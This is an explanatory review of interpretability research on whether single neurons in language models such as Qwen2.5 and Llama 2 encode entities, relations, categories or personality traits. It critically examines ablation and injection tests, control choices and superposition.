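Neurons A and B are equally active on average, but A scores eight times as high because it is steadier, as intended. Neuron C is only two standard deviations above its usual level, yet it scores higher than both because its two values nearly coincide. Yona and colleagues used only two prompts per entity, although their list of templates has 100 attributes. With only two values each, some of the around half a million neurons in a model of this size will produce nearly equal values by luck.

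Most of the top neurons didn't rank first by luck, though. Qwen2.5-7B gave the clearest results, and for 190 of the 200 entities, its top neuron is also the top neuron in the chat version. The additional training would probably have changed the top neuron in a near-tie like neuron C's.

In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the top neurons were in layers 0 to 5 of 28 (counting from 0). Yona and colleagues point out that the search covered every layer, so it wasn't restricted to early ones. But the score probably favours early layers. The two prompts differ in a single word, and in the first few layers attention has had little chance to carry that word's influence to the end of the name. Most early neurons will therefore produce similar values on both prompts, whatever they respond to. This bias can't fully explain the result, because the same score selected neurons from a wider and generally deeper range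 of layers in the four models outside the Qwen family.

The score also uses only generic prompts as a baseline, not other entities, so a neuron that responded to every famous name could rank first for all 200 entities. This did not happen in Qwen2.5-7B, where the 200 entities have 197 different top neurons.

### Reversing a neuron, then forcing it

A high score shows at most that a neuron responds to a name. To test whether the model's answers depend on the neuron, Yona and colleagues multiplied its activation by factors from 1 down to −3 while the model answered questions about the entity. They measured recall on a scale where 1 is the model's normal level, with its performance on unfamiliar names as a reference point. Multiplying the activation of neuron 10,941 in layer 2 by −3 cut recall about Obama to 0.123, while recall about Donald Trump, the control, stayed at 0.996.

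Across all 200 entities, 131 neurons passed this ablation test, meaning reversing each one damaged recall of its own entity without making the model break down. The pass rate was 68% for places and 54% for people. London, Paris and Tokyo each have a neuron that passed, while the top neurons for Berlin, Chicago and Milan failed.

Yona and colleagues describe these neurons as necessary for recall, but reversing a neuron's output can't show that. Suppose one neuron supplies a quarter of the signal that identifies Obama and other neurons supply the rest. Setting the neuron to zero would leave three quarters of the signal, while multiplying its output by −3 would turn its quarter into minus three quarters and cancel the rest. The reversal therefore shows that the model uses the neuron's output to recognise Obama, but other neurons may supply much of the signal too.

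In the reverse test, called injection, the team replaced the name in a question with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the residual stream at X to an average over many entities. This average marked X as an entity without identifying which one. They then set the Obama neuron to its activation when the text names Obama, or to an exaggerated version of that activation, and checked whether the first token of the right answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens.

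The team ran the test on the 131 entities that had passed ablation, with two questions for each. Given the real name, the model answered only 109 of these 262 questions correctly by the five-token standard, so the team reported injection results for those 109. The model got 63.3% of them right with the correct neuron forced, but 1.8% with another entity's neuron forced or with the average alone. Forcing the five top-ranked neurons together hardly helped, with 42 of 79 entities passing, compared with 41 when a single neuron was forced.

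The gap between 63.3% and 1.8% is too large to dismiss, but three choices probably inflate the first figure or make it harder to interpret. Yona and colleagues tried nine injection strengths for each entity, from 1 to 200, and kept the one that worked best. If a neuron's activation averages 0.5 across entities and is 4.5 for Obama, strength 1 sets it to 4.5 and strength 200 sets it to 800.5, far beyond what the model would normally produce. They acknowledge that choosing the strength per entity makes the result optimistic and that a fixed strength would be a better test.

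The scoring also counts only the first token of an answer. If the Obama neuron simply makes words associated with Obama more likely, "Michelle" could reach the top five even if the model hasn't looked up his spouse. Yona and colleagues mention this priming as a limitation. Asking many different questions about the same entity would help rule it out, because priming alone would promote the same words each time, but two questions per entity are too few.

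A stricter standard required the right answer to regain at least 30% of its normal probability and to do clearly better than with no injection or with the wrong neuron. In Qwen2.5-7B, the model where the method works best, 74 entities, or 37% of a list of very popular ones, had a single neuron that met this standard.

### The same tests in Llama

The results for Llama are much weaker. In Llama-3.1-8B, 40 of the 200 candidate neurons passed ablation, and only five of those 40 entities passed injection. In OpenLLaMA-7B, 33 passed ablation and 12 of those passed injection.

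| Model | Passed ablation, of 200 | Also passed injection | Same top neuron for other forms of the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 | no overall rate |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 | 30% |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 | 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 | 40% |

The injection column uses the stricter standard. For the four models outside the Qwen family, the team appears to have forced each entity's five top-ranked neurons together, so the table gives the matching figure for Qwen2.5-7B, 75 instead of 74. This makes Llama's result of five out of 200 (2.5%) look even weaker, since it may not come from single neurons.

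Yona and colleagues say they tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chat version, in their description of the experiments, but Llama-3.1-8B in their introduction and results. The difference may not matter much, since chat training changed the map so little in Qwen2.5, but anyone repeating the work would need to know which model they used. Their full table of neurons covers only Qwen2.5-7B, so it doesn't show whether any president is among Llama's five.

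A neuron might pass the first test and fail the second because several neurons each write a different part of what identifies Obama. Reversing one of them can spoil the whole, but forcing one supplies only its own part, however strongly it is forced. That would fit a model that spreads an entity's identity over more neurons than Qwen2.5 does. Alternatively, the search may have picked the wrong neurons. It tested only one candidate per entity under ablation, and with a score based on two prompts, a better neuron could easily have ranked second or tenth. The published numbers are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

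Yona and colleagues suggest that differences in training data might explain why Qwen2.5 stands out. The MLP's basic design is a less likely cause, since Qwen and Llama share it.

The last column of the table shows how often a different form of a name, such as an acronym or a translation, led to the same top neuron. Llama-3.1-8B did best of the four models here but tied for worst on injection. The percentages are rough because there were at most about 30 name forms per model, but they suggest that a neuron can respond consistently to an entity without being able to supply that entity to the rest of the model.

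### A person or a name?

Seven US presidents appear in the table for Qwen2.5-7B, and each has a different top neuron. Lincoln's is in layer 3, those of Obama, Jefferson and Madison are in layer 2, those of Trump and Washington are in layer 1, and George W. Bush's is in layer 0. The neurons for Lincoln, Obama, Jefferson and Trump passed the ablation test, and the other three failed. A shared neuron for presidents could still exist, because the table lists only the top neuron for each entity and a neuron for the whole category might rank lower. Researchers who look for category neurons use a different kind of search. Among the few actors in the table, Will Smith's neuron passed and Amitabh Bachchan's failed.

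Three pairs of entities share a neuron: Troy and Helen of Troy, Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Japan and the Empire of Japan. Both names in each pair end in the same word, and the team read the activations at that word. A neuron that responded to a specific entity would distinguish a woman from a city. The neuron for Troy passed the ablation test for the city but failed it for Helen, so it probably detects the word "Troy".

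However, the last word of a name doesn't always determine its top neuron. The top neuron for Mexico is in layer 1, while the one for New Mexico is in layer 4 and passed the ablation test. The model must therefore have combined "New" with "Mexico" by the time the layer 4 neuron responds.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced how Llama-2-7B combines pieces of words. They split words that the model normally reads as one token into two, for example "poor" into "po" and "or". With some splits, the model still ends up with nearly the same vector as for the whole word, but splitting "error" into "err" and "or" works badly. They then copied layer 1's attention output at the token "or" from the run with "po" into the run with "err", which moved the result towards "poor". Over thousands of such pairs, the copying closed 53% of the gap on average. Copying anything from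 before that point had no effect. So attention in layer 1 carries information from the first piece to the second, and the MLP in the same layer combines the two.

Several of the twelve models Busigin and Pinter tested encode word order by Llama's method, and those assembled words over one to five layers. Qwen's entity cells are at about the same depth. So an entity cell may be the point where the model recognises a sequence of tokens as one familiar name, much as it recognises "po" and "or" as "poor". The table for Qwen2.5-7B offers some support for this. None of the 16 top neurons in layer 0 passed the ablation test, while all eight in layer 5 did. If Qwen2.5 assembles names as Llama 2 assembles words, a layer-0 neuron would mostly receive "Bush" without "George W.". The comparison is loose, because Busigin and Pinter studied only ordinary English words that also exist as single tokens.

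The best evidence that these neurons track more than spelling is that different forms of a name often lead to the same neuron. In Qwen2.5-7B, most variant spellings and phrasings of "Barack Obama" led to the same top neuron. "FBI" and the agency's full name shared a neuron, as did "Paris" in several languages and scripts. A neuron that matched only one fixed string of tokens could not respond to all these forms. But these are only three examples, all extremely common in training text, and a neuron might learn to detect several common names for the same thing without tracking anything beyond the names.

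Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, distinguish two problems a model must solve to identify entities: variability, where one entity has several names, and ambiguity, where several entities share a name. Respellings and translations test only variability. A test for ambiguity would check whether the Paris neuron stays inactive when the text is about Paris Hilton, or whether "Georgia" activates different neurons for the country and the US state. The prompts used to locate the neurons are poorly suited to this, because "The role of Georgia" could refer to either place.

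Some film titles raise the same difficulty because they are also ordinary words. The neurons for "Cars", "Up", "Rent" and "Flight" all passed the ablation test, but in "The role of Cars" only the capital letter suggests a title, so the neuron for "Cars" was presumably chosen for responding to the capitalised word. "Saw" and "Power", the only two entities whose top neurons were in late layers, are also ordinary words.

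The method may also miss entities that the model doesn't gather at the last token. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, studied Pythia and Phi, two other families of open models. They took the vector at the last token of a name and trained an input that would make the model write out the full name from that vector alone. The best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly, compared with at most 9% of random three-token sequences, so the models treat names differently from arbitrary text. When the original sentence was also available, one Phi model reached 93%. For many names, the last token holds only part of the name, and the model can use attention to retrieve the rest from the earlier tokens.

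In the same experiments, a name's frequency in a large training corpus mattered more than its number of tokens. Yona and colleagues likewise report that popular entities more often have a reliable cell. Since even their list of 200 contains only popular entities, the success rate for minor actors and small towns is probably lower than any figure in their table.

### Pushing every neuron in a model

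Forcing a neuron up or down can have dramatic effects even when nobody has shown that the neuron responds to anything in particular. The website *Neuron Persona Library* reports an experiment on all 442,368 neurons of the chat model Qwen3-8B. The experimenters pushed one neuron at a time, up and then down, and asked the model "Who are you?" It normally replies that it is Qwen, a language model made by Alibaba Cloud. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or 3.9%, it described itself as someone or something other than an AI. For example, it replied "I am a smallpox virus" when neuron 271 of layer 7 was pushed up.

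It would be easy to call this a smallpox neuron. The push, however, does not involve the neuron's own activation. It adds a multiple of the neuron's output vector d directly to the residual stream h:

h ← h ± α · r · d / ‖d‖

Here ‖d‖ is the length of d, and r is the typical length of the residual stream at that layer. Dividing by ‖d‖ means only the output vector's direction matters. The strength α starts at 1.25 and falls in steps to 0.5 if the reply makes no sense. At 1.25, the added vector is longer than the typical residual stream, whereas in ordinary use a neuron's output is added to those of thousands of others in its layer.

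The reply is therefore evidence about what the later layers do with a very large vector in that direction. The experiment doesn't use the neuron's gate and up vectors, which determine when it is active, so the neuron might never be active on text about smallpox. The experiment also doesn't test whether the model needs the neuron to answer questions about the disease. A useful comparison would be to use random vectors of the same length and count how many replies also claim a new identity. If 3% of them did, most of the personas would have little to do with neurons.

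Under strong pushes, about a third of the replies also change if the computer processes different other prompts at the same time, even when nothing else differs. Clear personas are more stable, with 536 of 580 reappearing in every rerun. Claude Haiku 5.5, a language model, sorted the replies into categories, and no person has checked its labels.

The injection test for entity cells is stronger evidence because it started from neurons that respond to a particular name, required the right answer to a question about that entity, and compared each neuron with another entity's. Both projects cover Qwen3-8B, one in its base version and the other in its chat version, so their results could be checked against each other. In the base version, Yona and colleagues found a neuron for Donald Trump, number 9,290 in layer 3, that passed the injection test. If pushing the same neuron makes the chat version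 introduce itself as Trump, the two methods agree on at least one name.

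## Do categories and relations have their own sets of neurons?

An entity cell is associated with one name. A set of neurons could also be associated with a whole category, such as presidents, or with a kind of fact, regardless of its subject. For example, "The CEO of NVIDIA is?" and "The CEO of Panasonic is?" are about different companies but the same relation between a company and a person. Liu and colleagues searched Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B for both kinds of set, which they call concept neurons and relation neurons, respectively.

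### Ranking neurons by how well they classify prompts

Liu and colleagues took their facts from a dataset published with *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023), which covers 47 relations, and used 12 of the larger ones. Six are about people (mother, father, occupation, instrument, sport and playing position), and the others are about companies, products, landmarks and stars. The dataset has 821 facts about occupations but only 19 presidents. Its only relations specifically about presidents, their birth years and election years, were too small to include.

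For each relation, the team set 50 facts aside for testing and turned the rest into prompts such as "The CEO of NVIDIA is? Answer:". As positive examples, they used the prompts for which the first two tokens of the model's answer were correct. As negative examples, they used four times as many prompts about other relations.

They then treated every neuron as a classifier. A neuron's output, averaged over the tokens of a prompt, ranks all the prompts from highest to lowest. If the neuron goes with occupations, the occupation prompts should be at the top. Average precision measures how close a neuron comes to this. One goes down the ranking, notes at each positive prompt what share of the prompts so far are positive, and averages those shares. With two positive prompts among ten, for example:

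| Ranks of the positive prompts | Share positive at each | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1/1, 2/2 | 1.00 |
| 1 and 4 | 1/1, 2/4 | 0.75 |
| 6 and 9 | 1/6, 2/9 | 0.19 |

With four negative prompts for each positive one, a neuron unrelated to the relation scores about 0.2. Liu and colleagues kept the 3,000 highest-scoring neurons for each relation, or 0.36% of the 835,584 matrix columns they count as neurons in the 7B model. Most of the 3,000 were in the middle layers.

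Only high outputs raise a neuron's score, so a neuron whose output is strongly negative on every occupation prompt ends up at the bottom of the list, even though it is just as informative. For columns of the up matrix, the sign is arbitrary, so the ranking probably misses about half of the informative ones. This may explain why, when Liu and colleagues took all 3,000 neurons from the up matrix, silencing them did little damage to most relations, while silencing 3,000 from the gate matrix did nearly as much damage as silencing those found by the full search. Silencing either kind of column switches off the whole hidden unit, so the difference must come from which units the ranking selected.

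### Silencing the top 3,000

To test whether the models' answers depend on these neurons, Liu and colleagues set the neurons' outputs to zero and asked about the 50 held-out facts. None of the people, companies or stars in those facts had appeared in the prompts used for the ranking. Accuracy fell for most relations in both models. Zeroing 3,000 random neurons hardly changed accuracy, averaged over ten draws.

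Liu and colleagues conclude that these neurons are tied to the relation itself because they see nothing else that the two groups of prompts share, but the prompts also share wording. Each relation has only one or two templates, and every star prompt contains the word "constellation", so a neuron that responds to that word would score highly and also be active during the test. Answers can also recur, because 318 facts about professional athletes can't each have a different sport.

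A test in other languages makes it less likely that wording is the whole explanation. The team translated the test prompts into German, Spanish, French, Chinese and Japanese, and silencing the neurons they had found with English prompts usually lowered accuracy in those languages too. In one exception, silencing the 13B model's neurons for a landmark's country eliminated the correct answers in English but not in German.

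#### More neurons, more lost facts

Silencing 3,000 neurons reduced accuracy to zero in only one case, the country of a landmark in the 13B model. Silencing more neurons made the models fail on more facts, which Liu and colleagues call a cumulative effect. To check whether the added neurons alone were responsible, they took the 103 test prompts across the 12 relations that the 7B model still answered correctly with the top 1,000 neurons silenced but failed with 3,000 silenced. Silencing only the extra 2,000 neurons made the model fail on 25 of these prompts. It failed on the other 78 only when both groups were silenced.

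Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff, who invented the ranking method, got a similar result with GPT-2. In *Self-conditioning Pre-trained Language Models* (2021), they set the top neurons for a concept to the values they usually have when the concept is present. With 80 neurons set this way for "bird", a story that began "Once upon a time" went on to mention chicken-like wings. But setting such neurons to zero did not remove a concept from the model's text.

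The facts that the model still gets right after silencing may be the ones that appeared most often in its training text. Liu and colleagues used Dolma, an open collection of three trillion tokens, as a stand-in for Llama 2's training text and counted the documents that mention both the subject and the answer of each fact. For most relations, the facts the model still got right appeared in more documents than the facts it lost. The difference was statistically significant in the 13B model (p = 0.03) but not in the 7B model (p = 0.11).

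#### Sharing and interference

Some neurons matter to more than one relation. In both models, silencing the neurons for an athlete's sport made answers about playing position less accurate, but silencing the position neurons did not make answers about sport less accurate. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model has to identify the sport before it can name a position. Silencing the constellation neurons also made answers about which continent a landmark is on less accurate, perhaps because both relations involve location.

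Silencing can also improve answers, an effect Liu and colleagues call interference. In the 7B model, accuracy on people's mothers rose when the team silenced the neurons of five of the other 11 relations. These gains deserve some caution because each relation has only 50 test facts, so one extra correct answer adds two percentage points. The team also reports changes relative to the original accuracy, which makes them look larger for relations that the model answers badly.

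The effect of silencing one relation's neurons on other relations also differs between the two models. In the 13B model, silencing the neurons for a landmark's country worsened answers for several other relations that involve places, but in the 7B model it improved answers about continents. Liu and colleagues found no consistent pattern between the models, so knowing which neurons relations share in one does little to predict which they share in the other.

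Silencing up to about 3,000 neurons for one relation had little effect on the average accuracy of the others, which is the best evidence that the sets are selective. Silencing more than 3,000 to 10,000 neurons reduced accuracy on the other relations too. Silencing the top 50,000 for company headquarters brought accuracy on every relation close to zero, so that list must include neurons that are necessary for almost any answer.

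### Occupation, the relation closest to actors and presidents

The occupation prompts have the form "Martin Burrell works as a?", where the answer is "politician". A neuron that scores well on these prompts has to be active whatever the person's occupation. So even a set containing only occupation neurons would not be specific to actors.

Occupation was also among the hardest relations to damage. The 7B model still answered about 20% of the prompts correctly after the team silenced 50,000 neurons, 6% of all those they counted. In the 13B model, accuracy levelled off as they silenced more neurons. By contrast, silencing just 50 neurons in the 7B model cut accuracy on star constellations from 80% to 50%, and accuracy on instruments fell similarly.

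Liu and colleagues suggest that the number of possible answers explains the difference. A few neurons may be critical to a relation with few distinct answers, while a relation with many answers depends on more neurons. They suggest that the levelling-off in the 13B model occurs because it has memorised these facts especially well. The first explanation implies that continents should be the most fragile relation, since a landmark can be on one of only seven, but the two relations that Liu and colleagues single out as fragile are constellations and instruments.

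Guessing might account for part of the remaining 20%. If a fifth of the people in the test were politicians, a model that had lost all its information about them could still score 20% by always answering "politician". Comparing the result with the share of the most common occupation would settle this. Constellations may be fragile for a different reason. A star's name often contains most of the answer, as with "50 Persei E" in the dataset, whose constellation is Perseus. Turning "Persei" into "Perseus" is a narrower task than recalling someone's occupation, and may involve fewer neurons.

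### How much overlap chance would produce

If two relations share many of their top neurons, it is tempting to conclude that the model has a group of neurons for whatever the relations have in common. The overlap has to be compared with chance. Suppose one draws two sets of 3,000 at random from 835,584 neurons. Each neuron in one set has a probability of 3,000/835,584, or 0.36%, of also being in the other, so the expected overlap is

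3,000 × 3,000 / 835,584 ≈ 10.8

or about 11 neurons. More than 20 would be rare. In the 7B model, occupation and playing position share 297 neurons, about 28 times as many as expected. Mother and father share 2,053, or 190 times as many.

Such numbers can't be due to chance, but they could have several uninteresting causes. The calculation assumes that every neuron is equally likely to be selected, whereas the ranking mostly selects neurons in the middle layers. If both sets came entirely from the gate columns of ten layers, they would be drawn from 110,080 neurons, with an expected overlap of 82. The actual overlap of 297 would then be less than four times the expected one.

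Liu and colleagues attribute the 297 shared neurons to the similarity of the two relations, since playing a sport is roughly an occupation, but the wording of the prompts could also be a cause. These are the only two of the 12 relations whose English prompts end in "a?", as in "works as a?" and "plays as a?". The others end in phrases such as "the city of?" or "is named?". A neuron that responds to the article before the question mark would distinguish these two relations from the other ten, so it could rank highly for both. Ranking the neurons again with reworded occupation prompts would test this.

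The "mother" and "father" relations share most of their subjects, and their prompts differ by one word. They have two thirds of their neurons in common, so the "mother" set is closer to a set for questions about parents, or about celebrities' families, than to a set for mothers. Overlap is also a poor guide to what the neurons do, because Liu and colleagues found that silencing one relation's neurons does not necessarily impair another relation that shares many of them.

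### Neurons for companies, people and presidents

To find concept neurons, Liu and colleagues grouped the dataset's subjects into 11 categories, including companies, landmarks, superheroes, Pokémon and presidents. They wrote new prompts with endings such as "can" and "has a", as in "Lincoln has a". The positive and negative prompts use the same endings and differ only in their subjects. In this respect, the search for concepts is better controlled than the search for relations.

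The concept sets overlap with the relation sets where one would expect. In the 13B model, the company neurons overlap with the neurons for a company's chief executive, the city neurons with those for a company's headquarters, and the landmark neurons with those for a landmark's continent. But most neurons belong to only one kind of set, so the model seems to represent the subject's category largely separately from the kind of fact requested.

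The category "person" is an exception. In the 13B model, its neurons hardly overlap with those for relations about people, such as a person's mother. Liu and colleagues suggest that "person" is too general to have a distinctive set of neurons. In the 7B model, however, the two sets do overlap, so generality can't be the whole reason.

The team then silenced each category's top 3,000 neurons and tested the models on 100 prompts about members of that category. Accuracy fell sharply for Pokémon, superheroes and stars. In the 13B model, it stayed about the same for people and rose for presidents.

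The result for presidents is this study's closest test of a presidents cluster, but it is a weak test. The dataset has only birth years and election years, so every prompt asked for a year, and the prompts covered at most 38 facts about 19 men. Llama's tokenizer also splits a year into single digits. If the team applied their two-token rule here, any answer beginning with "18" would have counted as correct for 1861, and the test would mostly have measured whether the model knew the century.

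Liu and colleagues suggest that knowledge about presidents might be spread over far more than 3,000 neurons, or that the silenced neurons might hold other knowledge about presidents that interferes with recalling dates. Questions about presidents' parties, spouses or predecessors would help decide between these explanations. The experiment found neurons that respond to presidents' names but no sign that the model's answers depend on them.

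### A ranking returns a set for any category

A method that selects the top 3,000 neurons for a category will return 3,000 neurons for any category, whether it is presidents, people whose names begin with M, or a random list of names. Suau and colleagues define a concept as any collection of sentences that someone has labelled as containing it, so the method can't distinguish categories the model uses from categories the researcher chose.

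With few examples, some neurons will score perfectly by luck. If five of 25 unrelated prompts are labeled positive at random, a neuron that has nothing to do with the labels has a 1 in 53,130 chance of ranking those five highest, because there are 53,130 ways to choose five prompts from 25. Among 835,584 neurons, about 16 would do so on average. Liu and colleagues used hundreds of prompts for most relations, which rules out perfect scores by luck, but ranking the neurons would still produce a top 3,000 for a meaningless category.

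The stronger evidence comes from silencing, and there the choice of control matters a great deal.

#### Random neurons are a weak control

Top-ranked neurons are active on the test prompts, while randomly chosen neurons may be inactive. Setting active neurons to zero can impair the model whatever their role. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) suggests that an earlier report of a "language network" in language models may have resulted from silencing a few units with extreme values.

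Random neurons make a better comparison when they come from the same layers as the selected neurons. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) made this comparison for word classes such as nouns and verbs, in a model with 458,752 neurons. Silencing 5,228 selected neurons changed the word class of the predicted next word in 41.2% of cases, compared with 3.6% when the same number of random neurons was silenced in each layer. This large gap shows that the selected neurons matter for grammar, but not that noun neurons matter more for nouns than for verbs. Neurons needed for every word class would produce a similar gap.

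#### Other categories are a better one

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, used stricter controls on 11 language models, including Llama-3.1-8B and 70B, and on five models that also process images. To find units involved in reasoning about other people's beliefs, they contrasted ten stories about false beliefs with ten about outdated photographs. For mathematics, they contrasted hard sums with easy ones. They then silenced the highest-ranked 1% of units and, as controls, the lowest-ranked 1% and random units.

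The top units did no more damage than the controls. On one mathematics test, the bottom units did significantly more. The mathematics units also hurt performance on the false-belief tests more than the units selected for false beliefs did. Each unit is one number in a layer's output, and all of the layer's neurons contribute to it, so the result doesn't refute Liu and colleagues. But it shows that ranking units by activity can produce a convincing list of units that have no special role in the task.

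Categories closer to presidents and actors failed a similar check. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.2-3B sort encyclopedia texts into 14 categories, including artists, athletes and office-holders. They silenced the 30% of units in the second-to-last layer that were most active for one category. Accuracy fell by 99 percentage points on that category and by 91 on the others. Testing only the chosen category would have made the units look specific to it. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell only from 53% to 51%, so the silenced units may serve the sorting task as a whole. Here too the units are numbers in the residual stream, and 30% of them is a very large share.

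By this standard, Liu and colleagues' relation neurons do fairly well. They silenced each relation's set of neurons and tested the model on all 12 relations. With up to about 3,000 neurons silenced, the damage was mostly confined to that relation. However, they only compared real relations with one another and didn't include an arbitrary category.

#### Running the whole search on nonsense

An arbitrary category is the missing control, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes how to use one. The title refers to an experiment from 2009 in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "responses" with the standard analysis of the time. The paper recommends running an entire analysis on cases where there is nothing to find, for instance with shuffled labels or a network with random weights, and comparing the results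 with the real one. If B such runs produce a result at least as strong as the real one k times, then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

This comparison can change the conclusion. In one of the paper's experiments, classifiers that read the sentiment of film reviews from BERT's layers did much better than guessing at every layer, but not significantly better than classifiers trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

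For presidents, one could draw 20 random groups of 19 politicians and treat each as a category. For each group, one would use some members to rank the neurons, silence the top 3,000, and ask the model about the remaining members. The members of a random group have nothing in particular in common, so any damage would come from the ranking and silencing themselves. If silencing the presidents' neurons did more damage to answers about presidents than silencing any of the 20 random sets did to answers about its own group, p would be 1/21, or just under 0.05. One would also have to check that silencing the presidents' neurons did less damage to answers about politicians who were never president.

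Testing sets from further down the ranking also helps, as Suau and colleagues did in GPT-2. They forced the activations of 30 neurons at a time and measured how likely the model was to continue "The nurse said that" with "he". The top 30 for "man" had the strongest effect. The effect tended to weaken further down, though not steadily, since the neurons ranked 121 to 150 had a stronger effect than some higher-ranked groups. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021) likewise found that classifiers worked best with the top-ranked neurons, less well with random ones, and worst with the bottom-ranked ones. These rankings are therefore informative, but a cut-off at 3,000 or any other number doesn't mark the edge of a group.

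### Personality traits in Llama 3

Harada and Hamada (2026) later applied the same ranking method to more abstract categories. In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, they looked in Llama-3-8B-Instruct for neurons associated with the "Big Five" personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, negative emotionality and open-mindedness. They gave the model the 60 short statements of a standard questionnaire, each of which belongs to one trait, and asked it to name the trait. An "extraversion neuron" in this study therefore responds to statements about extraversion, and doesn't necessarily make the model itself more outgoing.

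The 1,000 highest-scoring neurons for each trait were mainly in layers 6 to 11 and 16 to 19. Agreeableness neurons were already common in the earliest layers. Harada and Hamada suggest that chat training may be the reason, because it rewards cooperative answers.

The sets for different traits overlapped far less than chance would predict, but the method makes low overlap likely. Statements about one trait serve as negative examples for the other four, so a neuron that ranks the extraversion statements highest must rank the conscientiousness statements lower, which reduces its score for conscientiousness. Harada and Hamada acknowledge that their search favours neurons specific to one trait and would miss neurons involved in two.

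They then tested whether changing the neurons could move the model from one trait to another. They raised the target trait's neurons to the top 1% of their usual range and lowered the original trait's neurons to the bottom 1%. They measured the effect on the trait name the model gave as its answer and on the output of a probe, a simple classifier trained to identify the trait from the residual stream at layer 16.

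Changing 30% of the neurons in layer 16 switched the probe's prediction to the target trait in more than 80% of cases for some traits, and seldom to a third trait. The setup made this result more likely, because the probe read the residual stream at the same layer where the neurons had just been forced to extreme values.

The model's answers shifted less, although here the researchers changed 30% of the model's neurons, about 137,600 per trait. The model chose the target trait in at most about half of the cases. Extraversion was the easiest to induce, while the intervention had little effect for conscientiousness and open-mindedness. Attempts to induce agreeableness or negative emotionality often produced "extraversion" instead. The experiment tested generated text only narrowly, since the model just had to choose one of five labels.

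When Harada and Hamada changed only the neurons in layer 16, where the probe's output had been easy to shift, the model almost never gave the target trait as its answer. They suggest that other parts of the model counteract the change.

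## Do single neurons mix unrelated concepts?

The searches for entity cells and for relation neurons both score neurons one at a time. If a neuron that ranks high for occupations also responds to Korean text and web addresses, calling it an occupation neuron is misleading, and silencing it will do damage that tests on occupations would miss. For several years, most interpretability researchers believed that neurons usually mix unrelated concepts in this way, so they studied other units instead. In late 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early, and others disputed their evidence within weeks.

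### The case against neurons, up to 2023

The best-known polysemantic neuron, in the early image-recognition network Inception v1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a similar neuron in a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. It responded to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests.

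Attempts to describe neurons in words also had little success. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata's October 2026 essay arguing for neurons, cites two results from 2023. A rater scored the neurons of Bricken's small model from 0 to 14, and the median score was 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started used one language model to describe another's neurons and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

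These results are dated because the models were old or tiny and the tools for describing neurons were new. A year later, Transluce's descriptions of the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached an average correlation of 0.61 with the true activations. The measures differ, but the gap suggests that weak tools were part of the problem in 2023.

At the time, Bricken and colleagues concluded that the neuron was the wrong unit of analysis. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of learned directions, only a few of which are active at once. They tried between 512 and 131,072 directions for their 512 neurons. They wanted more directions than neurons because of a theory about why neurons are polysemantic.

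### Three concepts in two neurons

Superposition is the theory that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, meaning its own combination of neurons, and letting the directions overlap. If the network instead reserved one neuron for each concept, it could represent only as many concepts as it had neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) worked out the theory on small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*.

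Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to register three things: whether a text mentions a president, a river or a recipe. Three directions 120 degrees apart will do:

president = (0.87, 0.5), river = (−0.87, 0.5), recipe = (0, −1)

The first number is what the concept adds to neuron 1, and the second is what it adds to neuron 2. To find out whether a concept is present, a later part of the network takes the dot product of the two neurons' values with the concept's direction and replaces negative results with zero. In the notation of Elhage and colleagues,

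x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where x lists the concepts present, the columns of W are the directions, ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is an adjustment that is zero in this example.

For a text that mentions only a president, the dot products are 1 for president and −0.5 for each of the others. The two −0.5 values are interference, caused by fitting three directions into two dimensions. The ReLU sets these values to zero.

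| Text mentions | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | President read as | River read as | Recipe read as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a president | 0.87 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a river | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a recipe | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a president and a river | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first three rows are perfect, the fourth is weak, and the information is lost in the last. The scheme therefore suits concepts that rarely occur together. If each of the three concepts occurs independently in 1% of texts, about 99% of the texts that mention any of them mention only one.

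Elhage and colleagues found that training produces such arrangements without anyone designing them. They trained a network to represent five concepts in two dimensions. It learned only the two most important concepts when all five were common, but stored more than two, with some interference between them, when the concepts were rare.

In the example, neuron 2 has the same value for presidents as for rivers, so a list of its top passages would contain both. Silencing it lowers the readings for presidents and rivers from 1 to 0.75 and eliminates the reading for recipes. Someone looking for a president neuron would not find one, although the layer registers presidents well.

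The example proves only that superposition is possible. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear how far their toy-model results would carry over to real networks.

### Two meanings without superposition

Researchers observe polysemanticity, and superposition is one possible cause. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists others. For instance, a layer might have enough dimensions for all its concepts without aligning each one with a single neuron. If two neurons represent two concepts in the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), the concepts are at right angles and don't interfere, but neuron 1 responds equally to both.

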